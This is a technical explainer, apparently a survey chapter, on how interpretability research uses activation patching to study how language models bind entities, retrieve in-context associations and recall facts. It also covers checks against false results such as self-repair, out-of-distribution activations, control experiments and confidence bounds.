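3. Draw a graph in which each input is a point, and connect two inputs if swapping between them gives the predicted output in both directions. Then search for a large group in which at least 98% of the possible connections exist.
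4. Train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to this group.

The group is the part of the input space where the hypothesis holds. The classifier guards against a group that exists only by chance in the sample, and the features it uses can suggest how the two kinds of input differ.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a small language model they had trained to evaluate a logical formula of the form "(*p* and *q*) or *r*". At one site, DAS found a subspace that seemed to hold the formula's final truth value, with an IIA of about 0.78. When they sorted the inputs, they found that the hypothesis held mainly when "*p* and *q*" was false. In those cases the formula reduces to *r*, so a site that held only *r* would look as if it held the final result. They therefore added "*p* and *q*" to the algorithm as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, eventually recovering the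 full structure of the formula.

The other inputs in this experiment also formed a consistent group, but this is weak evidence. When "*p* and *q*" is true, the formula is true whatever *r* is, so the predicted output for every swap within this group is "true". The model was already giving that output, so even a subspace with no effect would pass.

A second experiment, on a pretrained model, has the same weakness. Li and colleagues used a version of DAS to look for the subspace in which Llama-3.1-8B stores the language spoken in a city. The average IIA on held-out pairs was only 14.3%, but it was about 98% within groups of mostly English-speaking or mostly Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the language of two English-speaking cities should leave the answer unchanged, so these swaps hardly test the hypothesis. Swaps between cities with different languages mostly failed, and Li and colleagues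 conclude that the subspace captures a few coarse language clusters rather than language in general.

In a recall experiment, the equivalent mistake would be to group lists that have the same correct answer. The answer hypothesis would then predict that no swap changes the output. Counting only swaps that should change the output would avoid this.

In text about people and their drinks, the method also recovered a known weakness of the position hypothesis, which works near the ends of a list but fails in the middle. The number of patched runs grows quickly with the number of inputs, and testing every pair in both directions takes 999,000 runs for a graph of 1,000 inputs. Li and colleagues mostly tested hypotheses with a single variable, and they expect large consistent groups to be harder to find when several variables interact.

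## How pretrained models retrieve who goes with what

"Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. What does Ann love?" is associative recall in ordinary words. In the list, "Ann" is a key token and "pie" is its value token, and the "Ann" in the question is the query token. Such prompts differ from the synthetic lists in two ways. First, the question continues after the query token, so information has to travel from that token to the last token of the prompt, where the model answers. Second, the question can run in the opposite direction, as in "Who loves pie?", where the answer comes before the queried word in the list.

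A pretrained model could solve this by induction, storing a copy of "Ann" at "pie". It could also mark both words as members of the second pair and search for that mark later. Most research on binding in language models has looked for such marks.

### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. Asked about Bob, the model should answer "Bangkok". They proposed that the model gives Alice and France one abstract tag, a *binding ID*, and gives Bob and Thailand another. To answer, it looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's. In the simplest version, the model adds the tag to the vector for the word:

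$$z_{\text{name}} = f(\text{name}) + b_k, \qquad z_{\text{country}} = g(\text{country}) + c_k ,$$

where *k* is the number of the pair. The tags *b* and *c* can be different vectors, as long as the model has learned which ones belong together.

In one experiment on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, researchers replaced a country token's activations in every layer with those of a country from a text about other people, and kept the rest of the original text fixed. If Italy came first in the other text and replaced France, Alice's country, the model should say that Alice lives in Rome. It did in such cases, and its answers about Bob stayed the same. The activations for Italy therefore can't have been tied to the name of the person who lived there in the other text.

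Next, they changed the position embeddings so that the two names swapped positions in the text but their vectors otherwise stayed the same. The answers hardly changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, but it favoured whichever country came later, no matter who lived there. The tag is therefore not the word's location in the text, though it could still be an order number, such as "second pair", because the model had computed the vectors before the researchers moved them.

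The most direct test exchanged only the tags. Averaging the difference between the second and first countries' vectors over 500 texts removes almost all information about particular countries, leaving *c*₂ − *c*₁. Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should make the model swap Alice's and Bob's countries. Accuracy on the original pairing fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, and exchanging the names' tags instead had the same effect. Exchanging both the countries' and the names' tags should restore the original pairing, and accuracy was 97% for one person and 99% for the other. Using random vectors of the same length instead barely reduced accuracy.

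Tags from one task often worked in another. Feng and Steinhardt removed the tags from the country task, with three pairs, and inserted tags from other texts. Accuracy was 88% with tags from the country task itself, 80% with tags from a task about fruits, 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes, and 31% with random vectors, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy was only 47% with tags from short biographies, whose attributes are several tokens long.

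The tag exchange worked better in larger models of both families tested, LLaMA and Pythia. In one question-answering task, the model used a different mechanism, so binding IDs are common but not universal.

### Lookbacks

Binding IDs explain how a model could store a pairing, but not how the answer gets to the last token. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced how it gets there in short stories about two people. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must say what Carla believes the cup contains.

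They call the pattern they found a *lookback*. The model copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the *address*, sits at an earlier token next to something the model may need later, the *payload*. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to a later token. An attention head there turns the pointer into a query vector, which matches the key vector made from the address, so the head copies the payload to the later token. In ordinary induction, the model makes only the copy at the earlier token, because the query token already contains the word to match.

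What the model copies here are *ordering IDs*, which mark a word as the first or second person, container or drink. In the story about Bob and Carla, two lookbacks follow each other:

1. Carla, the cup and the coffee each receive a tag meaning "second of its kind".
2. The model copies Carla's tag and the cup's tag to the coffee token. They form the address, and the coffee's own tag is the payload.
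3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, their tags travel to the last token and form the pointer.
4. The last token matches this pointer with the address and fetches the coffee's tag, "second drink".
5. That tag now serves as a pointer. The last token matches it with the same tag at the coffee token and fetches the word "coffee".

Each patching experiment used 80 pairs of stories, and the layer numbers are for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. To test the last two steps, Prakash and colleagues used a source story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They copied the last token's vector from this story into the original one. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in every case, so the vector already contained the word.

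Between layers 34 and 52, the same patch made the model answer "beer", which isn't the correct answer in either story. This is expected if the vector contained "first drink", because Carla's tea is the first drink in the source story and Bob's beer is the first in the original. If the vector had contained Carla's name, the answer would have stayed "coffee".

To find the address, they reversed the order of the two sentences but kept the words the same. They then replaced the vector of each drink with the vector of the same drink in the reversed story. The vector for "beer" still represented "beer", but it now carried the tags of the second person and the second container. When asked about Carla's cup, the model used these tags and answered "beer". The effect was strongest in layers 33 to 38.

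The third experiment changed the tags at the person and container tokens, where they originate. The answer changed only when the researchers also froze the drink tokens. Otherwise, the address and the pointer changed together and still matched. Freezing the drink tokens kept the address fixed while the pointer changed, so the model retrieved the wrong drink. The effect appeared in layers 20 to 34. It is good evidence for two separate copies of the tags, since with a single copy there would be no reason for the freeze to matter.

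A similar pattern appeared when the story stated whether one person could see the other's actions. Patching only that sentence worked up to layer 23, and patching only the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between those layers, the intervention worked only when both were patched, as expected if one location holds the address and the other holds the pointer.

All these stories have two people, so each ordering ID only has to distinguish "first" from "second".

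### Separating three signals

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, asked whether order numbers would still be enough in longer lists. They copied the last token's vector between prompts designed so that different kinds of information would lead to different answers. One pair of prompts is:

Original: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?

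Source: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

| Signal | Content of the copied vector | Answer in the original list |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | jam |
| Lexical | The queried word, "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| No relevant signal | Nothing that affects retrieval | tea |

The positional and lexical signals correspond to the position and key hypotheses in the causal abstraction test. The less intuitive reflexive signal leads to the answer's token but isn't the answer itself.

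A model needs something like a pointer because tokens can't attend to later ones. For "What does Tim love?", the model can store "Tim" at the "tea" token and search for it later. For "Who loves tea?", the answer is "Tim", but the model processed that token before "tea" appeared, so it couldn't store "tea" there as an address. Instead, the model can copy a pointer to "Tim" forward to the listed "tea". The "tea" in the question retrieves this pointer and passes it to the last token, which uses it to find "Tim".

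The prompts above do not distinguish a pointer to "pie" from the word "pie", because both give the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the source answer to a word absent from the original list, such as "cod". A pointer to "cod" would not match anything in that list, but the model could still output the word itself. At the layer used for the main experiments, the model did not answer "cod". One layer later it did, so the model was not suppressing every answer missing from the list.

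### Strong at the ends, weak in the middle

The main experiments tested nine instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians. They also tested Gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on eight other tasks. In most of the ten tasks, a group has three items, as in "John performed rock music on the piano", and any of the three can be the answer.

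In gemma-2-2b-it, binding information gathers at the last token in layers 16 to 18. In later layers, that token's vector contains the retrieved answer. In each model, the researchers patched the last layer at which a patch did not yet transfer the answer, which was layer 18 in gemma-2-2b-it.

With 20 groups, the positional signal almost completely determined the output when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to a group in the middle, it explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour. Many of the other answers came from groups near the indicated position, so the signal was still present but less precise. The lexical and reflexive signals, which each point to a single group, accounted for much of the rest.

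The requested item's place in its group determined which of these two signals mattered more. The reflexive signal dominated when the model had to name the first item, because the queried words came later. The lexical signal dominated for the last item, and both contributed for the middle one. The pattern was similar in all nine models. In the Qwen family, the positional signal was stronger in larger models.

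Removing the target of a signal gave further evidence. The lexical signal had no target when the queried name in the source prompt was missing from the original list, and the reflexive signal had none when the source answer was missing from it. In both cases, the model relied on the blurred positional signal instead.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also traced where the signals came from by blocking attention between tokens in gemma-2-2b-it. When they blocked the last token from attending to the query token in layers 11 to 16, accuracy on the boxes task fell from 98% to 37%. Also blocking its attention to the token after the query reduced accuracy to 8%. Most of the binding information therefore reaches the last token through the query token.

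The next experiment blocked what the query token itself could read. On questions that depend on the reflexive signal, accuracy fell to 6% when the query token could not read the matching word in the list or the token after it in layers 8 to 12. On questions that depend on the lexical signal, accuracy stayed at 90% even when the query token could not read any listed item in any layer. These results fit the proposed mechanisms well, because the queried word is enough to produce a lexical signal, whereas a reflexive pointer has to come from the list.

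### What the 95% agreement measures

To test whether the three signals together explain the output, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a causal model that gives each group *i* a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.$$

The three signals point to groups *i_P*, *i_L* and *i_R*. The positional term is a bell curve around its group, with a width σ that depends on the group's place in the list. The other two terms each raise the score of one group. Twenty groups give 8,000 combinations of the three indices. The researchers ran 150 patches for each combination and averaged the network's output probabilities. They fitted the weights on 70% of the combinations and split the rest between validation and testing.

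The reported 95% is *Jensen–Shannon similarity*. For two probability distributions *p* and *q* with average *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2,

$$\text{JSS}(p,q) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with base-2 logarithms. The similarity is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that do not overlap. It is not the share of prompts on which the causal model predicts the right word. It also covers only the 20 candidate answers, after averaging over many patches, so it doesn't measure how well the causal model predicts the output on a single prompt.

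These are the scores for gemma-2-2b-it on the music task with 20 groups:

| Causal model | First item requested | Second item requested | Third item requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, position limited to one group | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without the lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional signal | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
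| Position alone, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position alone, limited to one group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The model that Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the prevailing view puts all its probability on the group at the indicated position. It scores 0.44 on average, below the 0.50 for a model that assigns equal probabilities. The measure penalizes putting all the probability on one group. If the network gives the indicated group a probability of 20%, the prevailing-view model scores about 0.39, wherever the network's remaining 80% goes.

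The comparison therefore makes position look less useful than it is. A bell curve around the same position, with no other signal, averages about 0.76. Much of the improvement over the old view comes from allowing a blurred positional signal, and the two other signals raise the score from about 0.76 to 0.95.

The full causal model scored 0.92 to 0.95 when the researchers repeated the fit on a sports task and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Replacing the bell curve with the network's measured response to position gave 0.96 to 0.98 on the music task, so the curve's shape accounts for part of the remaining error. The formula also omits some interactions. In the network, the lexical signal was stronger when it pointed near the positional one and weaker near the reflexive one.

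### Why short lists showed only position

Feng and Steinhardt used texts with two or three pairs, and Prakash and colleagues used texts with two people. The positional signal is sharpest for the first and last groups in a list, and a list of two has no others. A list of three has one middle group, which the model can still tell apart from its neighbours.

With two groups there are only two possible answers, so no pair of prompts could make each of the three signals predict a different answer. Both studies also asked only for the last item of a group, where the reflexive signal contributes least. Some earlier studies that used seven groups also found a positional mechanism, but it predicted the models' behaviour poorly.

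Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this explanation on two models by varying the number of groups from 3 to 20. The positional signal weakened in the middle of the list as the list got longer. Classifiers trained to read a group's position from the model's activations also did worse on longer lists, so the model's representation of position seems to become less distinct.

More groups also mean more text, so length alone could have caused the decline. To test this, the researchers padded the shorter lists with filler sentences to the length of the 20-group list. Padding changed the results only slightly, so the number of groups mattered much more than the number of tokens.

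### Longer and more varied text

Far longer padding did have an effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues placed filler such as "this is a known fact" between the groups, up to 500 tokens at a time. In gemma-2-2b-it, the mixture of signals changed little until the text had grown about tenfold. After that, the lexical signal weakened and the model relied somewhat more on position, even though the positional signal grew blurrier. With 10,000 tokens of padding, position was almost useless in the first half of the list, except for the first group.

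The researchers suggest that this could explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models miss information in the middle of a long text. The connection is plausible, but the filler contained nothing that the model had to bind, whereas real documents keep introducing new people and objects, which could weaken the signals sooner. Varying the wording of each group among 12 phrasings did not change the results.

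### Several relations for each person

The texts so far give each person one attribute, or one fixed set of items. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), Dai, Heinzerling and Inui studied texts that give each person several attributes. For example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. To find Berlin, the model needs to know which relation the question is about, as well as an order number for the person.

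The same three researchers, who introduced ordering IDs in 2024, now propose a grid with one index for the person and another for the relation. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, they could predict both indices from two to five directions in the vectors of the city tokens, most accurately around layer 15. They moved a city's vector across the grid while asking the model "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" The score for "Berlin" was highest when its vector was in the cell for Jose and the second relation, and fell as the vector moved away. Shifting only the relation index lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the answer in the neighbouring cell.

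The grid reflects meaning as well as order, since relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", gave similar vectors within it. Dai and colleagues chose a question that the model could not answer by matching a phrase in the text. Their results therefore extend the positional account but do not show how much the model would rely on the grid when it could match a phrase instead.

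Some studies still test with only two pairs. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a test that swaps the average vectors for "first pair" and "second pair" at the query token. It computes the averages on one set of words and tests them on another, which helps guard against vectors that carry particular names. But even a perfect result with two pairs would not show whether order numbers still work in the middle of a long list.

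#### Several bindings in one vector

Adding a tag to a word works because each word in the list has its own vector. If one vector had to hold everything, adding the vectors for Alice, France, Bob and Thailand would not preserve who lives where. Zhang and McCoy (2026) argue in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that models solve this by taking the outer product of a content vector and a role vector for each item, then summing these products, much as the matrix memory of a recurrent layer does. For sentences with a fixed subject, verb and object, such sums captured more than 60% of the variance in three language models' vectors at the final full stop.

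A model may store a pairing in a form that it cannot readily use. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that a token's vector has one slot for the entity under discussion and another, nearly at right angles to it, for the previous entity. The models it examined made only limited use of the second slot and struggled with a task that seems to require several bindings on one token. Newer frontier models can do this task, perhaps because they use the second slot more fully or do the task another way.

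## Checks that catch a false result

Even when a patch restores the answer on every list, the conclusion drawn from it can be wrong. The model may never produce the patched vector on its own. Changing a single site may also have little effect, because other components make up for the one the experimenter removed or already carried the same information.

### Activations the model never produces

A patched run combines parts of two computations. In the toy experiment, the vector at the 3 comes from a list that contains C, while the vectors at the other positions come from a list with H in place of C. Each vector occurs in an ordinary run, but no single input produces this combination.

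Swapping part of a vector can also create a combination of values that the model never produces on real inputs. Suppose two numbers in a vector always rise and fall together, so the model produces only (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Copying the first number of (1, 1) into (−1, −1) gives (1, −1), which later layers never received in training. Their response to it may have little to do with their normal behaviour. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work showing that patching estimates also contain interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and patched activations.

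Some of these departures are harmless, because no later layer uses the part that changed. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, therefore checks patches in two steps. It first records a component's activations on ordinary inputs, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and measures how far the patched activation *a* lies from them:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)} .$$

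It flags patches with *D* above 2 and labels a flagged patch harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the score difference under study.

Both thresholds need care. If natural activations follow a Gaussian distribution with *d* dimensions, *D*² averages *d*. A typical natural vector of 256 numbers then has a *D* of about 16, so a cutoff of 2 would flag nearly everything unless the distance is rescaled. It is safer to set the cutoff using *D* values from natural activations that were left out of the fit. The second threshold can't separate false effects from true ones, because restoring a site that holds the answer also has a large effect. A flag is a reason to repeat the test with another donor or corruption. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* scores such detectors on cases where the experimenters know which interventions mislead.

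### Later components that compensate

If ablating a head barely changes the output, the head may be unimportant, or later components may have compensated for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated single attention layers while a language model recalled facts, and found that another attention layer made up for part of the damage. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would have given the model an obvious reason to learn backups.

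"The Hydra Effect" reports that late MLP layers lower the logit of whichever token is ranked highest. If an ablation weakens that token, these layers may lower its logit by less. The output then changes little, even though no other component has replaced the ablated one's function.

To detect compensation, an experimenter compares the total change in the answer's logit with the change in the head's direct contribution to it:

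$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head adds 2 to a token's logit but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.5, later components have made up the other 1.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation, called self-repair, for the attention heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text, focusing on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete. Ablating such a head is therefore more likely to understate its role than to hide it completely. Holding later components at their original values, as path patching does, prevents the compensation.

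### Where a model stores facts

Redundancy has caused the most trouble in research on facts stored in a model's weights. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", for example, the answer comes from training, not from the prompt. In 2022, Meng and colleagues applied causal tracing, a noise-based form of patching, to GPT-2, and the results pointed to middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. They also found that a small edit to a single MLP layer could change a fact. Together, these results seemed to show that tracing finds the layer where a fact is stored, and that this is the layer to edit.

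Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the second half of that conclusion. They used two regressions to predict the success of an edit. The first used only which layer was edited, and the second added the strength of the tracing effect at that layer. Adding the tracing effect explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance in edit success, across several editing methods and several kinds of edit. Editing five layers instead of one, to match the number of layers that tracing restores, made little difference.

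The relationship was strongest in a variant called Fact Forcing, which leaves the noise on the subject and edits the model to give the correct answer anyway. This variant closely resembles the tracing experiment, yet tracing explained only about 3% of the variance.

These numbers show that the passage of information through a layer is poor evidence about where to edit, though tracing may still be right about where sufficient information passes. In a recall study, restoring an answer at the value token would likewise be poor evidence that this is the best place to control recall.

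#### Several routes to one fact

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layers that a fact actually requires. They used 2,000 prompts for each of two models, all answered correctly, and intervened only at the tokens of the subject's name:

1. Find the earliest layer whose output is enough, by copying that output into every higher layer and checking that the model still answers "German".
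2. Search for a minimal set of layers up to that point. The skipped layers receive activations from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates, so they can only supply "English". The search jumps as far ahead as it can without losing "German", then continues from there.
3. Repeat the search without the upper limit, to see whether a different set of layers also works.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
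|---|---|---|
| Average layer where the first path could end | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average length of the first path, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the second path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer where the second path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

"Non-contiguous" describes Qwen better than LLaMA, where two thirds of the first paths are contiguous. Redundancy is the more robust finding, since in both models four out of five prompts have a second path. In about a third of prompts, the start of one path also worked with the end of the other.

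The vector at the end of a path was necessary but often not sufficient. Replacing it and everything above it broke the answer in more than 94% of cases. But when the experimenters supplied only that vector and filled the earlier layers with activations from the other prompt, the first path failed in 44.5% of cases in LLaMA and 56.05% in Qwen. In many of these cases, earlier layers had probably already passed necessary information to later tokens.

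The search is greedy, so it can miss paths and may underestimate the redundancy. Hochman and colleagues leave open whether the models use the deeper paths in ordinary runs, or only when an intervention has blocked the first one. To check whether the foreign activations had distorted the search, they gave skipped layers the most recent vector from the path instead. The second path in LLaMA stayed about as long (8.99 instead of 9.47) but ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93. The number of layers a fact needs is therefore fairly stable, but their depth depends on which vector the experimenter gives the skipped layers.

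Hochman and colleagues suggest that this kind of redundancy explains the editing result. If a fact passes through several necessary steps, an edit can succeed at any of them, whether or not the fact is stored there. They did not test this explanation by editing the models.

A recall experiment that patches one site at a time can miss redundant sites. In Qwen3-4B, 30 heads patched together restored recall, although none of the top 12 did so alone. The check is to patch sites in groups as well as singly, and to test whether patching can make a correct answer wrong as well as restore it.

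#### Blocking connections in Mamba

Another way to trace a fact is *attention knockout*, which blocks attention between two tokens in a window of layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used it to trace binding signals. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) extended it to Mamba by setting individual weights to zero in the attention-like form of Mamba's state update. The experiments used windows of nine layers and 672 facts that all the tested models recalled correctly.

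Blocking the last token's access to the subject in the later middle layers made the correct answer much less likely in GPT-2 and in both generations of Mamba. GPT-2 relied on the words for the relation, such as "is owned by", in the very early layers, while the Mamba models relied on them in later layers. Within Mamba, blocking the slowest-decaying third of the channels did about as much damage as blocking all of them, while blocking the fastest-decaying third did little.

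These cuts are limited evidence for two reasons. Nine layers make up 37.5% of the smallest models, so part of the damage there comes from the size of the cut. Mamba's short convolution also mixes neighbouring tokens before the state update, so blocking one token in the state doesn't remove all of its information.

Blocking the last token from reading from itself in Mamba-1's final nine layers raised the correct answer's probability to nearly 1, however low it had been, and nobody has explained why. The cut may have removed something that normally restrains the model's confidence, like the late MLP layers in the Hydra work, or it may have put the model in a state it never reaches on its own. Until someone distinguishes between these explanations, the fall in probability from other cuts in the same layers also needs a control.

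### Control experiments

A control changes one part of a patch and keeps the rest the same. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, ran several controls on the same circuit. The prompts contained three-token patterns such as A B A, in which the third token repeats the first, and the models had to complete another pattern with new tokens. With one example, Gemma 2-2B was right 17% of the time. Copying in the outputs of the circuit's heads from a run with ten examples raised its accuracy to 88%.

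*Donors with the same structure but different tokens* test whether a head carries the rule or particular words. In Llama 3.1-8B, patching the heads that apply the rule gave 83% accuracy on this pattern with both these donors and matched ones. These donors gave 69% of the matched effect in Gemma and 52% in Qwen3-4B, so the heads in those models seem to carry something about the tokens too. Wessel also kept the prompt "A B" and changed the donor's rule. The continuation was A after a patch from an A B A donor and B after a patch from an A B B donor.

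*Random components* test whether any intervention of the same size would have the same effect. With no examples in the prompt, patching 16 heads of the circuit raised Gemma's accuracy from 1% to 56%, but patching random heads outside the circuit left it below 1%. In a related test, adding a function vector gave 86% accuracy, and adding random vectors of the same length gave 0.5%. This control rules out a benefit from random disturbance, but it can't measure how much the disturbance harms accuracy, because accuracy started at 1% and had little room to fall.

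If the experimenters selected the best components from a large pool, the control has to repeat that selection, because among hundreds of heads a few random patches will look useful by luck. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) does this by giving every head a random activation, ranking the heads by how well that activation restores the answer, and then patching the top ones together.

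The recall task allows a more specific control. In the corrupted list A 2 H 3 F 9 D 1 C, the experimenter can restore the vector at the 3 from a list with an unrelated key:

A 2 K 3 F 9 D 1 C

This vector comes from a real run and contains the same value, but no copy of C. If the model uses induction, the patch should have no effect. If the model answers 3 anyway, the original recovery didn't depend on the link between C and 3.

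*Held-out inputs* help avoid choosing a site because of chance patterns in the sample. *Several training seeds* matter when the claim is about an architecture, because a patching experiment tests only one set of weights. In the seven-architecture comparison, the narrow Mamba retrieved in a different layer from the wide one.

### Confidence bounds

Patching studies often report an average with no margin of error. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin that holds whatever the distribution of the scores. With *n* independent tests and an error probability δ,

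$$\text{margin} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

For 320 lists and 95% confidence, this is about 0.076. Mamba's restored fractions, 1 at the query token and 0.006 at the value token, differ by much more than that. The likelihoods of Mamba and DeltaNet differ by 5.5 points, which is less than the 7.6 points this allows. However, the inequality is conservative, and an interval based on the scores' actual spread would be narrower.

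This margin assumes that the experimenter fixed *n* in advance. In practice, people look at the results after 100 prompts, then after 500, and stop when the results seem clear, which makes a false result more likely. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses *confidence sequences*, which are intervals that are valid at every sample size at once, so they still hold if the experimenter looks early and stops. The simplest version is wider, with a margin of 0.070 at 2,000 prompts, compared with 0.030 for a single planned look.

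A second version tests each candidate average *m* with a series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on whether each new score will be above or below *m*. If *m* is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most one in 20. The 95% interval contains every candidate against which the gambler has not reached 20 units. When the scores vary little, the method rules out wrong candidates quickly. On circuits of 3 to 13 heads for indirect object identification in GPT-2, the margin at 2,000 prompts was about 0.005. Asiaee needed 102 prompts to confirm that the 13-head circuit restored at least 90% of the behaviour, compared with 1,875 for the simple version.

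In simulations with adaptive sampling and repeated checks of the results, the betting confidence intervals contained the true value in 93% to 100% of runs. The 93% is below the 95% confidence level used in the main experiments, but with 500 simulated runs per setting, chance could explain part of the gap.

Testing many sites requires a further correction, and the simplest is to divide δ by the number of sites. For the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-4B, detecting the average per-head effect of 0.024 estimated earlier would then take roughly 9,300 prompts under Hoeffding's inequality, far more than the 500 that Sathyanarayanan and Xu used.

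Asiaee's method also needs scores between 0 and 1, so he clips restored fractions to that range. For a site with no effect, clipping turns negative noise into zero but keeps positive noise, so the average is above zero. Scoring a random component the same way would show how large this bias is.

A narrow interval applies only to the interventions the experimenter sampled. Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer of an image classifier and tested whether the smaller network responded to swaps as the original did. The two networks agreed in 99.0% of tests when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

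### Tests with known answers

None of these checks can establish whether a method finds the right mechanism, because nobody knows the right mechanism in a pretrained model. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) therefore trained small Transformers on sequences from a process he had designed with four hidden states. At each step, the process emits one of six symbols with probabilities that depend on its current state, then moves to another state with fixed probabilities. The Transformers receive only the symbols.

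One check grouped each model's activations into four clusters and tested on new sequences whether the clusters behaved like the true states. The symbols almost identify the state in the easy version of the task, but they carry little information about it in the hard version. Each figure is an average over five training seeds.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Error in the recovered rules for moving between states** | | | |
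| Trained model | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained model | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Shuffled state labels | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| **Output error relative to the chosen state** | | | |
| No patch | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.0393 |
| Patch with the average vector for that state | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.0223 |
| Patch with the average vector for a wrong state | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.0228 |

In the easy version, the trained model does much better than the shuffled-label baseline, but an untrained model does almost as well, so training contributed little to that result. In the hard version, patching in the right state removes over 40% of the output error, but this doesn't count as a success because patching in the wrong state does the same.

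An average vector may itself be unnatural, so Abdullah X also swapped in activations from real sequences. In the easy and medium versions, activations from a different cluster changed the output much more than those from the same cluster. Only the medium version passed all these tests, including the comparison with an untrained model. The controls transfer to large language models more easily than the results do, because the models tested are tiny and the clustering method was given the number of states to find.

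#### Ranking the methods

Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks the connections between a model's components. The benchmark keeps the top share *k* of them, replaces the rest with activations from another input, and computes the faithfulness *f*, which is the restored fraction of the logit difference with the fully ablated model as zero. It summarises *f* over many circuit sizes in two ways:

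$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk .$$

CPR is higher for circuits that favour the correct answer more strongly. CMD measures the distance from the full model's behaviour, so lower is better. The two metrics can rank circuits differently, because a circuit that omits components that suppress the correct answer may favour it more strongly than the full model does.

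The benchmark also includes a network trained to contain a known circuit. For this network, the score is the probability that a method ranks a connection in the true circuit above one outside it, so random ranking scores about 0.5.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2, names task (CMD) | Qwen-2.5, names task (CMD) | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
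| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| The same, averaged over several steps between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

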